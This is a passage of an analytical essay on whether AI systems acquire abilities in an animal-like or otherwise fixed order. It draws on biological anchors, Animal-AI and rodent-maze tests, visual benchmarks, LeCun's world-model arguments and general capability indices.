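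Neuron counts aren't a reliable way to compare animals' abilities either. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds lack pyramidal neurons, which in mammals have long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Birds might therefore need more neurons than mammals to do the same computation. But the paper also suggests that the way neurons are grouped in a bird's forebrain could make the forebrain more powerful for some skills, such as using tools. Researchers can't rank animals' abilities by brain weight or neuron count until they know what a neuron contributes in each kind of brain.

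### Biological anchors

The most careful successor to these forecasts is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-like machine. Cotra also estimated the computing power needed to train one, and allowed for algorithms becoming more efficient.

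She based the estimate on several biological quantities, which she called "anchors". The lowest was the computing a human brain does while a person grows up. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest was all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, which she put at roughly 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between. For these, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimated the computing needed to train it from how existing networks learn.

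Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she changed it to about 2040, so it is too early to judge the forecast. The lowest anchor, which she had given little weight, has already proved insufficient by itself. Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 2022, and PaLM was not transformative in her sense.

Cotra's method doesn't require AI to pass through animal levels, but it does suggest a way to check the conversion on animals. If computing power is a good guide to ability, a model that uses about as much as a bee's brain should perform about as well as a bee. A later analysis tested this on few-shot image classification, which means recognising a new category after seeing only a few examples. Bees and neural networks can both do this. Using many approximations, the analysis found that the networks matched the bees with about a thousandth of the computing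 power.

The analysis took this as broad support for Cotra's framework, since a factor of a thousand is small beside the 17 orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest anchors. The result is much less useful for predicting what a "bee-level" model can do. The network was trained only for this kind of task, whereas a bee uses the same brain to fly, judge distances and find its way home. A network could therefore match a bee at recognising pictures with a thousandth of the bee's computing power, but even a network with a thousand times the bee's computing power might be unable to navigate back to a hive.

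## Have AI systems acquired abilities in the order animals suggest?

The ladder argument's first premise, that AI reaches animal levels in order, is false as a description of AI up to December 2026. AI systems have proved major theorems and rewritten very large programs, yet no robot can do everything a rat can. LeCun would accept most of this, but he replies that language models are not on the path to animal-like intelligence, so their uneven abilities can't show that the path has no order. This defence is reasonable, but it means the ladder argument doesn't cover the most capable systems of 2026.

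### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young, so natural selection has refined the circuits involved. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and people find it hard because their brains have had little time to adapt to it. Seeing feels easy because people are unaware of the work their brains do.

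In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss an example from Isaac Asimov's science fiction in which people test a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve a calculus problem. Computers can now solve such problems, and LeCun says the task turned out to be hard for humans but not especially hard to compute.

Moravec's paradox suggests that machines acquire abilities in roughly the reverse of the evolutionary order, but it is a very loose rule. People notice the examples that surprise them and tend to overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The availability of data may also explain part of the pattern, since there is a lot of text about mathematics and very little recorded data about how to grip a wet plate. If so, the order could change once developers collect more data on movement.

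### The Animal-AI Olympics

The most direct way to test the premise is to give machines the same tasks as animals. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) described a competition meant to do this, the Animal-AI Olympics. Like laboratory animals, the entrants did not know the exact tasks in advance. Each team submitted an agent, a program that chooses actions, and hoped it would be good at finding food in general.

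In *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, Crosby, Beyret and Shanahan describe tests in which the agent is a ball in a simulated square arena, which it sees as an image. Green and yellow balls serve as food, while red balls and red areas of floor end the test in failure. They kept the objects as simple as possible while still allowing a wide range of tasks. Walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks let them imitate many animal experiments, including detours around transparent barriers. The 300 tasks, each with three variants, were arranged in ten levels. The first level only required an agent to reach food in an open space. The eighth involved hidden objects, and the tenth using objects as tools.

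Teams submitted just over 60 agents to the Animal-AI Olympics. Most used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards and punishments. The winner, Trrrrr, passed 16 of 30 tests in which waiting brought a larger reward, according to the competition's website, and the top ten teams averaged 34 percent on them.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) then compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's agents on 40 of the tasks, four from each level. The children played the tasks as an online game and had twice as long for each one, to allow for slower reactions. On average, the children earned 61 percent of the available points and the agents 34 percent. The two groups did about equally well only on the two simplest levels, which involved going to food and choosing the better of several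 visible rewards. Both were poor at using tools, although at least six children solved each task.

The order of difficulty matters more for the ladder argument than the size of the gap. The children's scores fell fairly steadily from the first level to the tenth, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between level and average score. The agents' correlation was −0.38, which was not statistically significant. The agents did worse on level 3, which involves getting round fixed obstacles, than on several later levels. They also struggled with level 6, which repeats earlier tasks in different colours. Changing the colour of the walls and floor disrupted an agent that was simply heading for food, whereas the children coped with such changes.

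This is weak evidence against a common order, because the agents scored so low on most levels that any order would have been hard to detect. The designers also chose the levels themselves. No rat or cat took part, so the results cannot show which animal the agents resembled. Voudouris and his colleagues describe the study as a stepping stone toward testing animals in the same environment.

Later work tested an agent closer to the kind LeCun wants to build. Dreamer-v3 learns a world model and uses it to work out which actions will bring reward. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, trained it for 25 million steps on one variant of each of the 300 tasks, then tested it on all 900 variants. Dreamer would have come 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, behind agents that had never seen the tasks. A simple hand-written program that steered toward food would have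 come 27th, and one that acted at random would have come 60th.

So a world model does not by itself give a machine an animal's common sense, at least at this scale. More training would probably have helped, since Trrrrr trained for 70 million steps, although the runner-up trained for only 20 million. LeCun could also object that Dreamer learns partly by reconstructing images in detail, which he thinks is a mistake.

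### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models that could also take in images. The model received a picture of the arena and wrote a short script, such as an instruction to turn 45 degrees and go forward ten units. After the script ran, the model received a new picture. Each model tried each task three times.

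The models solved some tasks on the first two levels and very few on later levels. The children did better on every level, and the models never outperformed the ten best agents from 2019. Mecattaf and colleagues also showed the models a worked example with pictures, to match the video the children had watched, but this made no notable difference.

Some of these failures may have come from the set-up. A model that turned 180 degrees in one step never saw food that lay at 90 degrees. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food, rolled past it and had to turn around. They could also write at most 30 scripts per attempt. Similar contextual variables made pigeons seem to lack a concept of sameness. The three models are also more than two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

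### Rodent experiments as text

A newer test, *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), almost entirely removes the problem of steering. It recreates nine classic rodent experiments as small maps made of text characters. The model can move forward, turn left or right, or stay where it is. Its instructions are the same for every experiment and do not mention the goal, so it has to work out the goal from the rewards, as a rat would.

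Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7 percent of trials on average, compared with an estimated 78.9 percent for rodents and 38 percent for random moves. Three other models beat the rodent estimate. By this measure, language models had reached rat level by spring 2026.

The systems ranked differently in different experiments, which the average doesn't show. In the radial arm maze, four of eight arms contain food, and the animal has to remember which ones it has visited. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with 70 percent of the time for rodents and at most 10 percent for the six smaller, freely downloadable models. In the shuttle box, a signal warns of an electric shock, and the animal has to learn to cross to the other side in time. Rodents do this about 70 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the smaller models, succeeded 95 percent of the time, but most of the frontier models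 succeeded only 10 to 40 percent of the time. A very simple learning program with no language avoided the shock every time but never solved a maze.

These results do not fit a Guttman scale, because some systems passed the maze and failed the shuttle box while others did the opposite. Bugaud suspects that the frontier models were too cautious to act early when the rewards were noisy. If so, they may have been able to learn avoidance but did not show it in 50 steps.

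The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published learning curves, which show how animals perform after several sessions of training, and calls them order-of-magnitude reference points. In the water maze, a rat has to find a platform hidden below the surface, but the model's map shows the platform as a visible symbol. Each model's score uses the best of three ways of drawing each experiment. One model's score varied between 20 and 57 percent with changes to the interface alone, such as how many moves the model made at a time. The models have also presumably read about these experiments. The results are good evidence that a frontier model can work out a hidden rule from rewards, but they don't show that it could find its way through a real maze.

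### Easy for people, hard for models

By late 2026 the contrast between the hardest and easiest things models could do had become extreme. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Programmer Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

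That same November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four questions that differ only in details such as names or layout. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The best five were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When a family counted only if a model answered all four questions correctly four times in a row, those five averaged 86 percent.

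Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the underlying ability, since they can solve at least one question in almost every family. But extra tries hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, which scored 97.8 percent with one try and 97.9 percent when one correct answer in four tries was enough. It failed about 2 percent of the questions nearly every time, even though it could usually solve others that differed only slightly.

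Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all the models' wrong answers. Most often, the models misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to help with perception. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67 to 70 percent on visual ones.

The exam also offers a rare measurement of Moravec's paradox. People were least accurate on the mathematical and rule-following questions (76 percent) and most accurate on the visual ones (84 percent). The models scored 98 percent on the mathematical and rule-following questions and 83 percent on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

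The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions may have exaggerated this reversal. They kept only questions that at least one of several models had failed. Question writers may have had to make arithmetic and spelling questions fiddly to get a model to fail, which also makes them harder for people. The people also worked without calculators, and the two sets of scores come from different selections of questions.

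The exam also doesn't show that models are worse than people at easy questions. Four people tried one question from each of the final families and got 91 percent right, which is lower than the best models' score on a single try. People also make mistakes, but on different things than models do.

Other tests find much larger gaps in vision. In *BabyVision* (2026), the best model scored 49.7 percent on basic visual tasks, below six-year-olds and far below the adult average of 94.1 percent. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems of 17 kinds that require looking around a picture, for instance to count its separate regions. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the problems and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that general knowledge doesn't help answer.

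| Test in 2026 | Best model (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic visual tasks (January) | 49.7 | 94.1 (adults) |
| Rodent experiments as text (spring) | 86.7 | 78.9 (rodents, estimated) |
| Looking around a picture (July) | 10.6 | 96.1 (three people) |
| Short questions easy for people (November) | 97.8 | 90.8 (people, one question per family) |

The tests used different models, so some of the gaps have probably narrowed. Claude Fable 5, which solved 3.5 percent of the July problems, has had two successors, and consistency on Humanity's First Exam rose from 50 percent for the first to 74 percent for the second. Even so, for most of 2026 the same kinds of system could do advanced mathematics and still fail to count regions in a picture. Many animals have excellent vision but no mathematics beyond a rough sense of number. If vision is a lower-level ability than mathematics, these systems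 acquired the higher-level ability first.

### What robots can do

Robots are a fairer test of LeCun's view, which has always been about the physical world. They have improved considerably. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controlled a two-armed wheeled robot as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though it didn't always succeed. That October another company, 1X, began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. 1X planned to have an employee guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

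LeCun said in July 2026 that no robot was nearly as smart as a house cat. He has a commercial interest in this judgement, because his company depends on the idea that current methods will fall short. But robot makers rely on remote operators and large amounts of training, which suggests he is right that robots adapt poorly to new situations.

His claim is weaker if he means that robots are worse than cats at everything. A robot can put dishes in a sink, which no cat can do, while a cat can land on a narrow shelf it has never tried before. Cats and household robots are therefore another pair that a partial order leaves unranked. The claim that robots have not reached "cat level" is better understood as saying that robots are less adaptable than cats, which is plausible.

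### LeCun's reply

LeCun has argued since long before these results that language models are a different kind of system from the one he wants to build, partly because of what each has to predict. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited, but nobody can do the same for every possible next image in a video. A system that tries to predict every pixel also wastes resources on details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

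His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns the input into a summary. A second, the predictor, uses the summary of one part of a video to predict the summary of another part, such as what happens next. Both networks learn together, so the encoder comes to keep only what helps with prediction. The main difficulty is that the encoder can produce the same summary for everything, which makes prediction trivial and useless. If the predictor also takes a possible action as input, it becomes a world model that the system can use for planning.

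LeCun also argues that text contains too little information to teach a machine how the world works. He told TIME in January 2024 that a large language model learned from about 10 trillion tokens, each about two bytes long:

10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

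(The printed interview contains an error here, giving 16,000 waking hours but multiplying by 60,000.) By this estimate, the child has taken in nearly 60 times as much data through its eyes as the model has through text.

TIME's interviewer objected that text records the whole history of human knowledge, while a child's vision mostly conveys basic facts about three-dimensional space. LeCun answered that most human knowledge is basic in this way, and that people learn it before they can talk. This is a good answer for an argument about cats, because cats learn without text.

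The calculation itself is less convincing, because the number of bytes a learner takes in cannot measure how much it finds out about the world. A child staring at a wall takes in 20 megabytes a second and learns almost nothing, because each image is nearly the same as the last. And people born blind acquire common sense, although they still learn through touch, hearing and movement. But LeCun needs only the weaker claim that some knowledge is easy to get from experience and hard to get from text, and the models' trouble with vision supports that.

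His account also explains some of the models' odder mistakes. In *Learning Abstractions*, he says that developers train models on the most common questions, but there are always others they haven't covered, and when one comes up, a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found that in 8 percent of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the answer to a well-known puzzle even though the question had changed.

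On this view, the ladder is a prediction about machines with world models, so language models that prove theorems are no more evidence against it than pocket calculators are. LeCun told TIME nearly three years before the results of 2026 that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, so he can fairly say he did not invent this distinction to explain those results away.

His predictions about language models have been less accurate. In the same interview he said that they "can't really reason" and can't plan anything they haven't been trained on. That is hard to reconcile with new proofs of famous conjectures. He acknowledges that some systems generate many possible answers and use a second network to choose the best, but he calls these "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models). He may be right about pure language models, but that isn't very reassuring if developers are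 now building systems that aren't pure language models.

The prediction about world-model machines remains untested. LeCun left Meta to build them at AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round, according to Dina. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), one of the best published results for his approach, comes from his time at Meta. It describes a model that learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory should pick up objects and put them down. This is impressive for so little robot data, but far less than a cat can do. LeCun says that current AI systems "don't come close" to animals in understanding the physical world and planning.

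Researchers outside his company are also working on the lower levels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, made 1.5 million examples to teach video-generating models object permanence and that solid objects can't pass through each other. They thought this was necessary, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't teach these concepts reliably.

### Abilities off the ladder

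If the first premise covers all AI, the record therefore contradicts it. It may still be true of machines that learn about the world as animals do, but that narrower premise puts no limit on what other AI systems can do before someone builds a cat-level machine. Such systems have already proved theorems and, in tests, broken into simulated company networks. A developer who waited for rat-level AI before preparing for these abilities would have prepared too late.

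LeCun could reply that language models will eventually stall, and that only machines with world models will become superhuman in almost all areas. He may be right, but a system can cause severe harm with a few abilities, such as breaking into networks, that require little of a cat's understanding of space. Weakness in the physical world limits harms that would need a capable robot, though a person can often do the physical work instead.

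The two kinds of system are also unlikely to stay separate. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 on a model that had already learned from text and images, because that knowledge helps a robot follow instructions and recognise household objects. Anyone who develops a good world model will have the same reason to connect it to a language model. The first machine with a cat's grasp of the physical world may therefore also have everything a language model learns from text.

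## Do AI abilities rise together along a scale of their own?

AI has not followed an animal order, but it might have an order of its own. If every model acquired the same abilities in the same sequence, a developer could use a new model's place in that sequence to predict which abilities would come next. The best evidence for such an order is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

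### One number for each model

Models from different years are hard to compare directly. Early models get almost everything wrong on hard benchmarks, recent models get almost everything right on old benchmarks, and few models have been tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks together. Examiners use a similar method to compare pupils who sat different exams.

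Each model gets an ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is a logistic function of α × (C − D):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The result is an S-shaped curve. A model scores close to zero when its ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50 percent when the two are equal, and close to 100 percent when its ability is far above. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the models' actual scores. The search doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computing that went into their training.

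Epoch AI maintains a current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks when Epoch AI's *Overview* described it. The units are arbitrary, so two models serve as reference points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model at 150, which is 4.6 points above their difficulty, the expected scores are:

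WeirdML: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59 percent

ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72 percent

For the weaker model, at 140, the scores are 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while the stronger model scores higher on ARC-AGI. So even if a single number determined everything a model could do, the benchmarks would not have a fixed order of difficulty.

If the slopes were extremely steep, every model would pass all the benchmarks below its ability and fail all those above it, a pattern called a Guttman scale. Real slopes are much shallower. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. The slopes are shallow partly because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so a model can spend a long time passing only some of them.

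Some benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that nobody would expect a general-purpose model to score higher on the harder one. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 mini, at about 142 on the index, scored 78 percent on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

### How much one number explains

Ho and his colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The abilities they estimated match most users' impressions. In their units, which differ from the index's, Claude 2.0 has an ability of 1.40, GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81 percent of the variation in scores. That figure slightly overstates how well the formula would predict new scores, because the researchers calculated it from the same scores they used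 to fit the formula.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what remains after the first dimension. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what is left, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, as one would expect of a general ability.

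The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Claude's. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. The remaining components were small enough to be noise.

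Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their formula's errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

Half the variation is a large share, somewhat more than the general factor usually accounts for among people. The figure may be too high, because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which probably made the data look more orderly.

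Even a very strong first component could have either of two causes, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

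The difference matters for safety because in the contingent case, the order in which abilities appear depends on what developers pay for. A company could bring a dangerous ability forward by several years just by collecting the right training data. Epoch AI thinks the Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and did not also get exceptional mathematical ability. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence. But neither rules out substantial transfer between tasks. Early language models, for example, outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks after training on ordinary web text.

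### Time horizons in different domains

A ranking of models doesn't show how good any of them is at a particular kind of work. For that, it helps to measure difficulty in a unit that applies to many kinds of task, such as human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, estimates time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and Tesla's self-driving data.

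The calculation uses the same logistic curve, with difficulty measured as the logarithm of a task's length. At the typical slope for METR's software tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would therefore complete about 65 percent of 50-minute tasks and 35 percent of 200-minute tasks.

By mid-2025 the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics competitions. Their horizons for visual computer use (operating ordinary programs and websites through the screen) were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes if we take 100 minutes as typical of the first group. Self-driving was improving much more slowly than any of these, so the gap between it and software was growing.

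Some of the shortfall in computer use may have come from models misclicking even when they knew what to do. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were about as short on WebArena, the other benchmark, where models could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it, so inaccurate clicking can't easily explain the whole gap.

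Human working time also doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, so if length alone determined difficulty, it would have succeeded in roughly half its attempts on most of these tasks. Other features of the tasks determined most of the results, even within software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

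In other domains, length has little effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would fall below 50 percent only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. That would not mean the model could do a day's work, because a question about a long video may depend on a few short scenes.

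Ho and his colleagues found that their single ability score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's software horizons, compared with typically 62 percent for individual benchmarks with enough data. So one score can be a good guide to how models compare at software, even though the same models' horizons differ a hundredfold between software and clicking through menus.

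Computer use has since improved a great deal. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best systems completed a little over 40 percent of OSWorld's tasks, while people completed about 73 percent and took a median of 112 seconds. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a later version, OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 89.3 percent for that model on part of OSWorld 2.1. The versions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but computer use is no longer the obvious weakness it was. Meanwhile, software ability has improved beyond what existing tests can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

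### Eighteen scales instead of one

Another approach is to decide in advance which abilities matter and measure each separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Co-author José Hernández-Orallo has long worked on measuring human, animal and machine minds in the same terms.

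A written guide explains what a task demands at each level of a scale, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. For example, in the best-known test of understanding false beliefs, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might need level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o used the guide to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings correlated well with those that five people had agreed on (0.86 on average across the scales).

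The researchers then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale than on that one. These abilities can be used to predict particular failures. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Comparing the totals, 9 for ability and 5 for demand, would lead to the opposite prediction.

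The profiles look rather like the results for primates. Two old models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, were low on everything, and OpenAI's o1 was among the highest. Researchers can rank the models at these extremes, but many in between have no clear order, because one is better at some abilities and another at others. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Reasoning, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds depended more on whether developers had trained the model to work through a problem step by step. A small reasoning model could therefore be better than a large ordinary one at logic and worse at history.

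These profiles also helped predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. When a model got one question right and another wrong, a program that used only the questions' demand levels gave the first a higher chance of success about 84 percent of the time, on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For kinds of task the program had not seen, this figure was between 73 and 85 percent, depending on the model.

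All 15 models are now old. Most of the questions required no spatial reasoning, and only about 300 involved modelling other minds. The profiles are therefore least informative about the spatial and social abilities that a cat-level machine would need most.

### Adding up an uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. To compare AI with people, the researchers divided a standard theory of human abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both models had a profile which the researchers call "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others that people find easier. They did well in domains that rely on knowledge and very badly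 at storing new long-term memories.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights. A system that retains nothing from one session to the next loses at most ten points, so it could still score 90 percent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes other ways of averaging, which reward consistent competence across the domains. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, instead keeps the whole profile, comparing a system with a sample of people on each of ten faculties. Keeping the profile seems best for safety, because any average discards information about which abilities are missing.

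AI abilities were still uneven in 2026, but the weak spots had changed. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve every environment at launch. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Yet Opus 4.7 did better than the estimate for rodents on Bugaud's text mazes, where it also had to work out what to do from the results of its actions. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

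Anthropic's results for Fable 5.2 also show the ranking of models changing from test to test. Of two other models in the comparison, one led by 65.6 to 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, but trailed by 44.8 to 71.0 percent at reading charts. Fable 5.2 beat both models on both tests. As with Zhou's models, the best model is easy to identify, but the others are hard to rank.

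### How a general factor can coexist with large gaps

A general factor describes how scores vary together, which is a separate matter from how high they are. As Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out, psychologists use "general intelligence" for the correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities. Consider three imaginary models with these scores, in percent:

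| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Counting objects | Remembering last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

The first three columns are perfectly correlated, and a single factor accounts for all the variation in the table. Yet model C, the best of the three, can barely count and remembers nothing. The last column has no effect on the analysis because the models don't differ on it. The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou's scales, points out that the same is true of real models. An ability that nearly all models of a generation share, or that nearly all of them lack, won't show up as a factor. People as a group change slowly, but the abilities that AI models have in common differ from one generation to the next, so the factors researchers find can change too. Earlier studies of language models found one, two or three factors,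 depending on the models and benchmarks they used.

Comparing models from different years also raises the correlations. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, those who are better at long division will also tend to be better at high jump, because both improve with age. The relationship would be much weaker within a single class. Similarly, a benchmark comparison that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5 mixes a possible general ability with two and a half years of improvement in everything developers worked on.

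The developers also tend to train on much of the same text, copy one another's methods and compete on the same published tests. Their models are therefore less independent of one another than separate species are. If the models gain abilities in the same order, these shared practices may be the reason.

The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, and it includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent. This is sensible, because a test on which every model scores zero can't distinguish between them, but it means that the index mostly reflects tasks that models can already partly do. METR adds that benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and easy to score, which makes them easy to train on. Its own comparison included little on the main skills of management or nursing, the two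 most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

A correlation across models also doesn't fix the order in which abilities appear. In the imaginary table, programming comes long before counting. If a fourth developer trained a model to count objects in millions of pictures, that model could count well before it could program. Abilities would still be perfectly correlated across the other three developers' models, and nobody could have told from their data that the order could change.

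### What such a scale can forecast

A scale based on AI's own results is good at forecasting similar results. If a general-purpose model has taken several benchmarks, its position on the scale gives a reasonable estimate of its score on another benchmark of a familiar kind. Researchers can also extend the overall trend to forecast later models. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, because models trained to reason step by step were just arriving.

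Forecasts for the hardest benchmarks are likely to predict success too late. When almost every model scores near zero, the data contain little information about where scores start to rise. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If the ability is dangerous, predicting success too late is a worse mistake than predicting it too early.

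Equal distances on the scale may not be equal increases in ability, either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where a statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The step from 140 to 150 on the index is as large as the step from 130 to 140 only in the sense that the same formula produced both. A safety tester can't work out from these scores what a model at 160 will be able to do to a computer network.

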